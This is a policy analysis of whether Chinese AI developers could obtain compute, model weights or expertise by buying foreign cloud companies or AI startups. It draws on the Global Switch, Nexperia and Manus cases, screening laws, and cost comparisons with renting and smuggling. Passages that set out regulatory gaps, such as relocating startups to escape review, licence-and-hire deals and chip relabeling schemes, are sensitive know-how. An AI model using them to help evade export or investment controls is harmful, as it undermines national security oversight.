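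In Australia, the Treasurer decides whether to approve foreign investments, on advice from the Foreign Investment Review Board (FIRB). The Treasurer can reopen an approved deal in exceptional circumstances, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2021). This power would help against a buyer that promised to keep serving the acquired company's bank customers and then took the company's chips for its own use.

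### What the reviewers ask about

Lawyers disagree somewhat about how far governments have moved toward reviewing computing power itself. In Gao's article, one Freshfields adviser lists computing resources among the core concerns in AI deals, along with training data and key researchers. But Ninette Dodoo, a Freshfields partner, says regulators' two main concerns about foreign purchases of data centers are who could access the data and the facility, and whether the service would keep running when demand surged.

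The conditions governments attach to deals tend to concern data and continuity. For British deals involving public bodies, Reed Smith expects conditions that protect sensitive data and keep existing public contracts in force. The EU regulation's common criteria include the functioning of critical entities, the availability of critical technologies and continuity of supply.

Freshfields' adviser recommends that Chinese investors choose data centers that serve no defense, emergency or health customers and hold no highly sensitive data, and that they ideally take a passive minority stake and leave a local team in charge. A cluster that only trains AI models could meet the first two conditions. It would be a low-risk target by the usual tests, even though it offers the capacity that export controls are meant to deny.

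Rules about continuity of service would still have a helpful side effect. If a government made the buyer keep serving existing customers, the buyer could not use those customers' chips for its own training run. This protection would last only as long as the contracts and would not cover chips that were idle when the deal closed.

### Global Switch

Chinese investors bought Global Switch, a London-based data center company with sites in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, in stages from 2016 to 2019. The purchase is the closest large precedent for taking over a data center company. In December 2016 Elegant Jubilee, a consortium led by the steelmaker Jiangsu Shagang, paid £2.4 billion for 49 percent, which already gave it joint control, as Perez reported in *Chinese group pays £2.4bn for 49pc stake in data centre developer*. Elegant Jubilee bought another 2 percent in early 2018. A second Shagang-backed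 consortium bought about a quarter later that year, and the sellers sold the rest in 2019. Data Center Dynamics puts the total price at £6.3 billion.

The British response was mild. *Global Switch*, by ukctransparency, describes a government distracted by Brexit and committed to a "golden era" of relations with China. When asked about the sale in Parliament, Prime Minister Theresa May said Chinese investment would continue. Britain had no dedicated screening law at the time, although ministers could intervene in some mergers on security grounds. The later act lets ministers call in deals only as far back as November 2020, so it does not cover any of these purchases.

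Australia immediately imposed conditions on Global Switch, whose two adjoining data centers in Sydney held government data, including Department of Defence files. From December 2016, the Australian business had to operate as a separate company. According to Allens (2024), the law firm that advised on the eventual sale of the Australian business, Global Switch's former owner kept legal ownership of that business, while Global Switch, by then partly Chinese-owned, received the economic benefits.

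Defence also decided to leave the site. It set aside up to A$200 million and planned to finish by 2020, but by May of that year it had removed only its most sensitive data. In the meantime, it kept guards at the site around the clock, and FIRB's staff monitored whether the company obeyed its conditions. Defence completed the move about four years late, according to ukctransparency.

By 2020, the Australian sites were also losing many of their government tenants because of the Chinese ownership, ION Analytics reports. Shagang tried to sell the sites that year and failed. In 2024, the asset manager HMC Capital agreed to buy them for about A$2 billion (How, *China-linked investors offload Sydney data centre for $2b*).

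In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that a Chinese-linked entity had acquired a London data center that stored sensitive government information, and that ministers had briefly considered destroying it, according to BeBeez's *Bloomberg claims UK gov't considered destroying London data center with Chinese owners* (2025). The Cabinet Office denied that anyone had compromised the systems used to transfer the most sensitive government information, as Newswav's *China breached UK security to obtain 'extremely secret' government documents, claims Cummings* reports. Bloomberg did not name the site, but ukctransparency considers Global Switch a leading candidate, based on hints from a former government adviser. It is still investigating whether the company handled sensitive British data at all.

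These worries were all about data. Global Switch rents out data centre space, and buying it gave Shagang no AI chips. According to DLA Piper (2026), Global Switch's Docklands site in London now hosts H100 and H200 chips for CoreWeave, which Global Switch says is the largest deployment of this hardware in Europe. The site has 224 megavolt-amperes of power, which could run more than 100,000 H100s even after allowing for cooling.

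The Australian arrangement would suit a cloud company better than it suited a landlord. If an independent party held legal control and the Chinese investor received only profits, the investor could not reassign the chips to itself. Australia could impose the arrangement because it reviewed the deal before closing. It then had to maintain the separation for eight years while the business was losing its most important customers.

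### Newport Wafer Fab and Nexperia

Nexperia is an example of governments intervening after the buyer has taken control. The Dutch company, owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that go into almost every car. In July 2021 it raised its stake in Newport Wafer Fab, a large chip factory in Wales, from 14 percent to 100 percent.

The British screening act was not yet in force when Nexperia took over the semiconductor factory, but it allowed ministers to review earlier deals. They called in the acquisition in May 2022 and on November 16 ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of the factory, fearing that the owner could revive advanced semiconductor work there and gain access to expertise in the surrounding cluster of companies. The American firm Vishay completed its purchase of the factory in March 2024. Nexperia had controlled the factory for 16 months before the order and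 kept it for another 16 months afterward. The first period alone was long enough for five consecutive 90-day AI training runs.

The Dutch government intervened in Nexperia itself in 2025. Wingtech had taken over the company in 2019, before the Netherlands had a general screening law, so the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law on the supply of essential goods. On September 30 he gave himself the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. He said poor management risked moving technology and production capacity out of Europe.

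Nexperia's senior managers went to a company court in Amsterdam at almost the same time. On October 1 the court suspended the chief executive, who was also Wingtech's founder, and six days later it placed nearly all the shares under independent management. A court that acted this fast could stop a training run. At Jupiter Systems, by comparison, 322 days passed between the American president's order and the appointment of a receiver.

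A court might not be able to protect a cloud company in the same way. The Dutch court relied on insiders' evidence of mismanagement, and a buyer that planned to seize a cloud company's chips could replace such insiders on the first day.

Days later, on October 4, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package most of the chips the company makes in Europe. Carmakers warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America. Nexperia's European head office then stopped sending wafers to its Chinese factory, which had begun to reject its instructions. After China eased the ban, Karremans suspended his order on November 19, but the European and Chinese operations remained split. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept the chief executive suspended.

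China would have less direct leverage over a foreign cloud company, because the chips would already be in the host country and would not need to be packaged in China. The company's customers could still lose service if the owner held the administrator accounts or if equipment makers stopped supplying it during a dispute. The host government would also have to expect retaliation in unrelated industries, which could make a small country slow to act against a buyer even when its law allowed it to.

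### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has no general security review comparable to CFIUS. Since 2021, foreigners have been able to own 100 percent of most companies there. The exceptions include defense and telecommunications, but not data centers as such. A large deal may need approval from the competition authorities, which consider market power but not who will use the chips.

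In practice, the Emirati state has stronger control because state-linked companies such as G42 and Khazna own or run the largest AI sites. A Chinese developer could not buy one of these sites without the government's agreement as an owner. American licenses for the chips may also restrict who can control or use them. The danger in the Emirates is therefore more that the government would approve a takeover, or rent out the computing power instead, than that a takeover would go unnoticed.

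### A Malaysian or Singaporean cloud company

Data center companies in Southeast Asia come up for sale. In November 2026 the Canadian pension fund La Caisse was in talks to buy part of Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore-based operator with sites in Malaysia, Thailand and India, according to The Straits Times' *Canada's La Caisse in talks for stake* (2026). Bridge's owner, Bain Capital, wanted to sell at least 40 percent at a valuation of $5 billion for the whole company. ByteDance was the anchor tenant at one of Bridge's Malaysian sites. In June of that year, the American owner of the Malaysian company Aims was also sounding out investors, according to The Business Times' *DigitalBridge is said to explore options for Malaysia's Aims Data Centre* (2026).

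Both companies are mainly landlords, so a cloud company with the same structure would be more useful to a buyer short of chips. Suppose a Chinese developer buys all the shares in a Singapore holding company whose Malaysian subsidiary owns 12,000 H100s.

Singapore has had a screening law since 2024, the Significant Investments Review Act, but it applies mainly to companies that the government has designated by name. A buyer must report a 5 percent stake in such a company and get approval before reaching 12 percent. The first nine designated companies came mostly from defense engineering and energy, and none was a commercial AI cloud provider. The government can also review the sale of any other company that has acted against Singapore's national security, but a cloud company that has done nothing wrong would not obviously qualify just because its new owner is Chinese. Notification under Singapore's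 merger control rules is voluntary.

Malaysia has no general screening law. It licenses cloud providers and may attach conditions to tax incentives, including a duty to report new shareholders, but neither amounts to a security review. Since July 2025, companies have had to notify the trade ministry before they export or transship American AI chips. That rule would not require notice if a company changed owners but its servers stayed in Johor. As of 2025, Malaysia also lacked general merger control, although the government planned to introduce it.

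Other governments could review the sale only if the company had a business in their territory. Japan could review a sale that included a Japanese subsidiary once its amendment took effect, and Germany might be able to review one that included a German subsidiary. The seller could separate such a subsidiary before the sale, as Imagination did with its American business. The developer would probably not have to report the purchase to the US government, although using the chips on a large scale would require a BIS license.

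So if the holding company is not on Singapore's list and has no subsidiaries elsewhere, the developer could probably take control without prior security approval from any government outside China. The Chinese government would know about the sale, because Chinese companies have to register or seek approval for investments abroad. Singapore and Malaysia would more likely learn of it from the press, from the banks that lent money for the chips, or from customers whose contracts the new owner wanted to end.

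## Buying AI startups for model weights and expertise

When a government orders the sale of a cloud company, the chips go to the next owner. The buyer of an AI startup, however, can copy its model weights in hours and keep using them after giving the company back, and the buyer's engineers will remember what they learned. The fourth premise of the loophole argument, that a buyer could use its purchase before a government undid the deal, is therefore almost always true of weights and expertise. The third premise, that the target holds something worth having, is much more doubtful, because few startups that a buyer could afford have frontier weights, and Manus, the startup in the best-documented case, had none.

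### What a buyer can copy and keep

The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection, which is ordinary in a data center, can transfer that in about 13 minutes. At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes a little over two hours. A developer can slow down a thief by limiting outgoing traffic, but a company that buys the developer can tell the staff to lift the limit.

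The copy needs little hardware to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two eight-chip servers could hold a terabyte of weights with some room left over. Serving millions of users would take far more chips, so a developer short of compute could not use the model as widely as its original owner did. The developer could still study the model, train it further for a particular purpose, or train smaller models on its answers.

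Copied weights lose value as newer models overtake them. The buyer also gains only the copied model's advantage over the best one it could have downloaded for free, so a startup's weights are hardly worth buying if its model is no better than the leading open ones.

Expertise takes longer to transfer than model weights, because the startup's staff have to stay and explain their work, and they may resign instead. But expertise may be worth more. Experiments can use more compute than the final training run, so an engineer who knows which ones failed can save the buyer some of that compute. If a regulator later orders the buyer to sell the startup, the buyer's engineers will still know what its staff told them.

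The best weights belong to companies that are nearly impossible to buy quietly. Google is one of the largest companies in the world, and investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars each. The affordable targets are smaller model developers, and companies that build products on other firms' models.

### Manus and the Benchmark investment

Manus belongs to the second group. Butterfly Effect, the company behind it, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that breaks a user's goal into tasks, browses the web, writes and runs code, and returns finished work.

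In the spring of 2025, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus AI. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reports that the US Treasury then asked Benchmark whether the deal fell under new restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI. Benchmark had not notified the Treasury because its lawyers had advised that it didn't need to.

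The lawyers' first argument was that Manus was a "wrapper," a product built around existing models. It ran on models from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others, and fine-tuned only some of them. This argument is convincing about weights but less so about expertise. Ji Yichao, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, wrote that the agent had shown "emergent capabilities," and in 2024 he had published a series of open models meant to reproduce OpenAI's o1, then one of the most advanced reasoning models.

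They also argued that Manus was not technically Chinese. Its parent was a Cayman Islands company, its employees worked in four countries, and it kept its data on Western-run servers outside China. But wherever a company is incorporated, the US rules count it as Chinese if its headquarters or main place of business is in China, or if Chinese persons hold at least half of it. Manus still had its Chinese offices at the time.

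Manus closed them in July 2025, moved to Singapore and reincorporated its parent there. Crellin (2026) writes in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* that the move let the company get around both American investment restrictions and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. This may overstate how far the move avoided the American restrictions, since Chinese founders and investors still count toward the 50 percent test after a company moves.

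### Meta's purchase and China's order

Meta acquired Manus on December 29, 2025, for about $2 billion, and said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership." That condition mattered because US investment rules exempt an American buyer that takes over all the Chinese-held interests in a company, provided the company no longer counts as Chinese afterward.

Meta obtained Manus's agent software and a team that knew how to build it, but not the underlying models, which Manus used under contracts with their makers. A Chinese takeover could have ended Manus's access to one of its main models, because Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would stop serving companies more than half owned by Chinese firms. Other wrappers that depend on Anthropic would face the same risk if a Chinese firm bought them.

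China's Commerce Ministry said on January 8, 2026, that it would check the purchase against the laws on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. In March the authorities summoned Ji and the chief executive, Xiao Hong, to Beijing. They then barred both men from leaving mainland China but let them travel within it, according to HaystackID, a legal technology company.

On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. Meta replied that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law." By then Meta had owned Manus for four months and had integrated its operations.

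### How China reached a company in Singapore

The NDRC acted through China's foreign investment security review, which has existed in its present form since 2021. A foreign investor must file before investing in a military-related business or taking control of a company in another sector important to national security, including key technologies and important information technology. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), "control" can mean a majority stake, enough votes to materially influence decisions, or some other way of influencing a company's business, staff, finances or technology.

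A review can have three stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days, about five months in total, and officials can extend the last stage. If they prohibit a deal that has already closed, they can order the parties to restore the position they were in before it.

These rules cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China, yet Meta had bought a Singapore company that had shut its Chinese offices. The order was a single sentence and gave no reasons, so lawyers have had to infer how the NDRC justified its authority. Zhou thinks the NDRC looked at the substance of the business. The founders were Chinese, engineers in China had developed much of the technology, and the data had connections to China. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) adds that the order named the Manus "project" instead of a legal entity.

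O'Melveny also explains why China would have chosen this law over others. China's controls on technology exports and data could restrict what left the country, but they didn't let officials reverse a change of ownership. Competition law did, but the regulator would have had to find evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasoning. China's export controls had the same gap as the American ones, and China used investment screening to fill it.

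This would be harder for the United States. Suppose the founders of a Californian AI startup move its staff and weights to Singapore, close the American office, and sell the company to a Chinese developer a year later. By then the startup would no longer be a US business, so CFIUS would normally have no authority over the sale. CFIUS could argue that the founders had planned the move to evade review, but a year of real business in Singapore would make that difficult to prove.

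China's approach may prompt founders to leave earlier, before they have built anything that officials could call Chinese. Buyers also can't tell how much of a connection to China is enough for officials to intervene. O'Melveny suggests that buyers of important Chinese-developed technology consider approaching the NDRC before closing, even when the company has moved abroad.

### What the separation gave back

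The table shows how long Meta had Manus before each step of the separation. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (Cheng, 2026) gives the dates of the purchase and the data deletion.

| Event | Date | Days after the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Ministry announces its review | January 8, 2026 | 10 |
| NDRC orders the parties to undo the deal | April 27 | 119 |
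| Meta cuts Manus staff off from its internal data | Start of June | About 154 |
| Manus begins deleting some users' data | August 23 | 237 |
| Manus announces its independence | September 1 | 246 |

China moved quickly by the standards of investment screening. President Trump's order to sell Jupiter Systems came more than five years after the purchase. But Meta had announced the Manus deal publicly, and Chinese officials started looking at it within days. Even so, a buyer that wanted to copy model weights, which takes an afternoon, would have had 119 days to do it.

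Ownership was the easiest thing to reverse. In June 2026, early investors including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund planned to buy Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By August, Tencent was expected to take the largest stake but not control, 信報財經新聞 reported in *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* ("China Reportedly Plans to Lift Travel Ban on Manus Founders"). When Manus declared itself independent on September 1, it said its founding team would stay in charge but did not name the new owners.

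Separating the data was more complicated. Manus deleted data that certain users had generated since December 29, after giving them a chance to back it up and restore it later. It said it did this to comply with rules "in specific jurisdictions," as quoted in AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Those users lost access to their accounts for about two days.

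Know-how was the hardest part to recover. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026), citing a memo seen by Bloomberg, reports that Meta told its employees to move their existing Manus projects onto Meta's own systems and to start no new ones. Meta therefore kept the work its staff had done with the product. It is not public whether Meta's engineers also copied Manus code, or whether they deleted any they had copied. Even without the code, they could have learned from the people who wrote it, since they had all been in the same company for about five months.

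China had unusual leverage over the two founders because a travel ban kept them within reach while the companies negotiated. This gave Meta and Manus a strong reason to cooperate. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) ("Beijing to Lift Travel Ban on Founders of AI Company"), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in August that Beijing planned to lift the ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. At the time, the NDRC still had to approve the separation plan.

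Two weeks after Manus became independent, China introduced border rules that let it stop citizens from leaving if they break technology trade rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The United States has no comparable power to keep an ordinary engineer in the country during a merger review. If CFIUS forced a Chinese developer to sell an American startup, the startup's researchers could resign and join the developer abroad.

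The Manus case is weak evidence about frontier models because Manus trained no models of its own and the buyer, Meta, was an American company with strong reasons to stay on good terms with regulators. A buyer that had copied frontier weights could have complied with every step in the table and still kept the copy.

### The American control on model weights

The United States created an export control on model weights but never enforced it. BIS introduced the control, classified as 4E091, in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to export a model's weights to any country if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations and its developer had not published the weights. By Epoch AI's estimates, the control would have covered Grok 4 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Manus had no weights that it would have covered.

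Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The entry stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster reports.

The loophole is now wider for model weights than for chips. Chip controls apply when the new owner ships the hardware to China, but weights that are on no control list can usually be sent there without a license, as long as the recipient is not a listed company and does not plan a prohibited military use. An unlisted Chinese developer that bought an American AI company could send the company's weights to Beijing, and in most cases it would break no export rule.

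### Must an AI developer's buyer still file with CFIUS?

The removal also affects investment screening, because CFIUS's filing rules refer to the export control lists. The parties to a deal must file if the target develops a critical technology and would need US authorization to export it to the investor. Critical technologies include items that BIS lists for regional stability reasons, as it had listed 4E091.

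While the entry existed, a company that developed closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations was therefore developing a critical technology. The license requirement applied worldwide, so a Chinese buyer also met the second condition and had to file before closing. BIS's promise not to enforce the rule probably did not change this, because the test is whether the export would require authorization, not whether BIS would penalize exporting without it.

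Since November 19, weights alone no longer trigger the filing requirement, even if the buyer is on the Entity List. BIS may require a license for the export in that case, but restrictions on a particular buyer do not make an unlisted item a critical technology.

Buying an AI developer can still require a filing for other reasons. If the developer designs its own advanced chips, it develops a critical technology that needs a license for China. If it holds sensitive data on enough Americans, as a popular chatbot company may well do, a state-owned buyer must file. But a private Chinese buyer of a company that only makes software may not have to file.

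Reviewing a deal before it closes matters more for weights than for chips. If CFIUS finds an unreported cloud company takeover after a month, it can still interrupt a 90-day training run. But a buyer that has had a frontier model for a month has had time to copy it hundreds of times, so only a review before closing protects the weights. A filing requirement makes such a review likely. It also puts the seller at risk of a fine for not filing, so even a seller that doesn't care who gets the model has a reason to insist on it.

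In practice the loss is probably small. Few developers train above 10^26 operations, a foreign bid for any of them would attract press coverage, and CFIUS can still review a takeover if nobody notifies it. The gap is more serious for minority stakes. If a developer does not otherwise qualify as a TID US business, a foreign investor can take a board seat and see its technical secrets, and CFIUS cannot review the investment.

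Europe, by contrast, is expanding its screening of AI investments. Britain already requires approval for purchases of many AI developers, and from 2028 every EU country must screen investments in technology for models with "systemic risk." A Chinese developer might then need approval to buy a French AI company but not a similar one in California.

### Commerce's action against Anthropic

The US government can restrict a model even without a standing control on weights. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. It describes the broader result as a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order of that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

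The 4E091 entry was still in the regulations in June, but BIS can also inform an individual company that a particular export needs a license, even if the item isn't on any list. If Commerce learned that a Chinese firm was about to buy an AI developer, it could use this power to forbid the developer from sending its weights abroad.

But Commerce would have to learn of the deal first. It already knew about Anthropic's models and whom to contact. A small developer with a new owner might send its weights to China before anyone in the US government had heard of the sale. An instruction to one company also would not restore the general filing requirement, which depends on published lists.

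### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

A buyer can get much of what it wants from a startup without buying the company. It can license the technology and hire the founders and engineers, while the startup carries on under new management.

In December 2025, Groq, an American company that designs chips for running AI models, announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive license to its technology. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other employees would join Nvidia, according to the announcement. Groq said it would stay independent under a new chief executive and continue its cloud service. CNBC reported a price of $20 billion.

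Both companies are American, so the deal raised no question of foreign investment. If a Chinese developer copied the structure, it would be hard to say whether CFIUS could review the deal. The buyer in CFIUS's warehouse example took over staff, customers, equipment and software. Nvidia only hired staff and licensed technology, while Groq kept its customers and its cloud service. CFIUS could argue that the engineers and their technology were the real business, but an ordinary license or job offer is not an investment. When Congress expanded CFIUS's powers in 2018, it dropped a provision in an early draft that would have covered some transfers of intellectual property, and left those to export controls.

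Export controls would probably suffice for Groq's technology, because sending advanced chip designs to China generally requires a license, but they no longer suffice for model weights. If neither a model nor a Chinese company is on an export control list, an American developer could license the model to the company, and several of the developer's researchers could take jobs there. The two governments might then have nothing to review except visas.

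In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection and licensed its models without buying the company. That September, Britain's competition regulator decided that the deal was a merger it could review, and then cleared it. China's security review might also reach such deals, since it covers investments made "through other means" and counts influence over a company's staff or technology as control. CFIUS could adopt a similar reading, but its rules offer less support for one.

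Such a deal would also be harder to undo than the purchase of Manus, because there would be no company to sell back. A government could order the buyer to stop using the licensed technology, though it would be hard to check whether the buyer had kept copies. It could not order the engineers to return to their old employer, which might have little left to offer them.

### American investment in Chinese developers

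CFIUS and most other screening authorities review foreign investment coming into their countries, while the rules that Benchmark encountered cover US investment abroad. Those rules took effect on January 2, 2025, and require US investors to report some investments in Chinese chip and AI companies and forbid others. For most AI systems, the rules require a report if training used more than 10^23 operations and ban the investment if it used more than 10^25.

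The aim is to deny Chinese developers more than cash. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a rule proposed in October, refers to the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment and help companies succeed. For instance, an investor can introduce a startup to customers and engineers or help it get compute. A restricted developer could therefore gain some expertise by selling part of itself to an American firm, without acquiring anything.

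Congress gave the program a firmer legal basis in December 2025 by passing the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The proposed rule would implement that law while keeping existing definitions where the law allows, and the Treasury is taking comments until December 7, 2026. The program has received roughly 100 notifications in about 21 months, or about five a month. That count leaves out investors who decided, as Benchmark did, that they had nothing to report.

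Neither the current program nor the proposed rule would stop a Chinese developer from buying an American startup, since both restrict only what US persons do with their own investments. Both could matter to Manus again, though, because in June 2026 it was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. If it did, American investors could no longer argue that the company wasn't Chinese, and would have to rely on the argument that it was only a wrapper.

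## Buying compared with renting, smuggling and using subsidiaries

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could lawfully rent 10,000 H100s abroad for a year for roughly $220 million. Buying a cloud company that owned the same chips would have cost around $1 billion and involved lenders, customers and perhaps regulators. Premise 5, that buying is more attractive than the other routes, was therefore false for most developers. BIS has since made renting much harder, but its new rule restricts owners' use of the chips in the same way as renters'. The one clear advantage of ownership now is that a company the developer controls won't refuse to serve it, which mostly helps a developer willing to break the rule.

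### Renting abroad

Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China rents 23 percent of its computing power abroad in 2026. About two-thirds of that demand goes to Southeast Asia. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in the region.

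Single rental deals have been larger than the chip fleets of many small cloud companies. The Daily Perspective's *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that ByteDance gained access to 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Aolani Cloud in Malaysia. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so these chips match roughly 80,000 H100s. The British cloud company Nscale has about $3 billion in leases with Chinese firms, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Tencent is to get 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia, equivalent to about 15,000 H100s.

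American providers have served Chinese firms too. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. But Carnegie thinks Chinese companies mostly prefer third countries, because they know Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

The main risk for a developer that rents chips is losing access to them. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States can monitor Chinese developers on rented chips and cut them off "almost instantly," and counts this as a reason to let the rentals continue. But it also gives developers a reason to pay more for chips that nobody else controls.

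### Smuggling

Smuggled chips are hard to count, and the US government has no practical way to recover them once they are in China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Subtracting the 23 percent that China rents would leave about a quarter for smuggling, although the two figures come from different estimates. Grunewald also cites a report, based on two people's accounts, that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into the country.

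The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At New Carlisle's ratio of computing power to electricity, those chips would have the computing power of about 950,000 H100s, more than CoreWeave probably owned at the end of 2025.

Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China. Taiwan records where it sends goods, while China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. Some of the gap is ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But the servers that arrive through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average,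 far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade is worth $11 billion or more in 2026.

Licensed sales probably account for only a small part of this. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 licensed H200s have entered mainland China. At eight chips and $400,000 per server, they would be worth $2 billion.

Evidence about individual companies is less clear. In a late 2025 audit, Nvidia failed to find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, but it later said it had identified "substantially" all of them.

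People who smuggle chips risk prison. In the largest of three cases in Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, defendants allegedly relabeled at least $160 million worth of chips in American warehouses and declared them as "adapters." A developer can avoid doing the smuggling itself by renting smuggled chips inside China. Financing filings cited by Grunewald suggest that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has done so. The filings list the servers' owner as a drone distributor and the previous seller as part of an online liquor business. Moonshot disputes the filings.

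### Subsidiaries and licensed sales

Before BIS issued its guidance in May 2026, some Chinese firms apparently ordered Nvidia's Blackwell servers through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reports officials' worries about these purchases but gives no total. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* cites a source who told the *South China Morning Post* that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands. It is unclear whether that means chips or servers, which typically hold eight chips each.

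Tom's Hardware suggests that these orders could explain a 366 percent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. However, independent cloud companies that bought chips to rent to Chinese customers would have caused the same rise. The figure therefore shows that the two routes together were large, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Since January 2026, Chinese firms have also had a way to buy some chips openly. BIS now reviews applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming it will refuse. The chips must pass independent tests in the United States, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff when they arrive there for export. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a supplier may ship China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers. The Chinese buyer must also keep unauthorized parties from using the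 chips remotely.

Demand has been weak partly because Chinese authorities, according to Asia Times, asked major technology companies to consider domestic chips first. Even so, the 40,000 H200s in Grunewald's estimate are more than three times the hypothetical cloud company's 12,000 H100s. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory.

### What 10,000 H100s cost for a year

Suppose a developer needs 10,000 H100s for one year, which is 87.6 million chip-hours. If a provider charges $2.50 per chip-hour, including power and maintenance, renting the chips costs $219 million. It would cost $175 million at $2 per chip-hour and $350 million at $4.

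Assume the takeover costs $100,000 per H100, within the range implied by CoreWeave's value in early 2026, or $1 billion for the whole company. Assume also that the developer could have earned 10 percent on that money elsewhere, and that electricity, staff and building rent come to $50 million. The developer uses all the chips itself, so the company has no other income. The net cost depends mainly on how much the developer recovers by selling the company after a year.

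| How the developer gets the chips | Net cost of one year | Cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rents them | $219 million | $2.50 |
| Buys the company, recovers 80 percent of the price | $350 million | $4.00 |
| Buys the company, recovers 50 percent | $650 million | $7.40 |
| Buys the company, loses everything | $1.15 billion | $13.10 |

To do as well as it would by renting, the developer would have to recover 93 percent of the purchase price, even though the chips would be a year older and the customers would have left. The table leaves out those customers' claims for damages. Keeping the company longer would not help much, because after running and financing costs the developer would save only $69 million a year in rent. At that rate, it would need more than 14 years to earn back the price, and the chips would be obsolete long before then.

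The result depends heavily on the company's price. If a struggling seller accepted $500 million and the developer later recovered 80 percent of that, the year would cost about $200 million, slightly less than renting.

Ordering new chips is also cheaper than a takeover at the full price. Megaspeed's imports averaged about $34,000 per chip, and most of those chips were faster than H100s. At that price, a subsidiary could buy 10,000 chips for $340 million, although it would still need a building and power.

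### Why takeovers have been a minor route

The next table compares five ways a Chinese developer could carry out a large training run. The speeds are rough judgments, and the legal status is as of December 2026.

| Route | Legal? | Speed | Visibility to governments | Who can stop the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting outside the United States | Only with a license | Days or weeks if chips are free | Medium, since the provider keeps records | The provider, almost at once |
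| Smuggling chips into China | No | Uncertain | Low | In practice, only China |
| Ordering through a foreign subsidiary | Only with a license | Months | High if the supplier checks the parent | The host country, or suppliers over time |
| Buying licensed H200s | Yes | Months | High | China, or BIS for later orders |
| Taking over a company outside the United States | Purchase probably yes, large-scale use only with a license | Months | High unless a nominee buys | The host country, landlords, lenders, or suppliers over time |

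A takeover is about as slow as ordering new chips and usually more public than renting. It also needs lawyers, bankers and often the consent of the target's lenders, any of whom may ask what the buyer plans to do. Before November 2026, a developer could instead have rented the same chips within weeks. In TechSpot, a Singapore data center executive calls renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers that want the best hardware and a legal arrangement.

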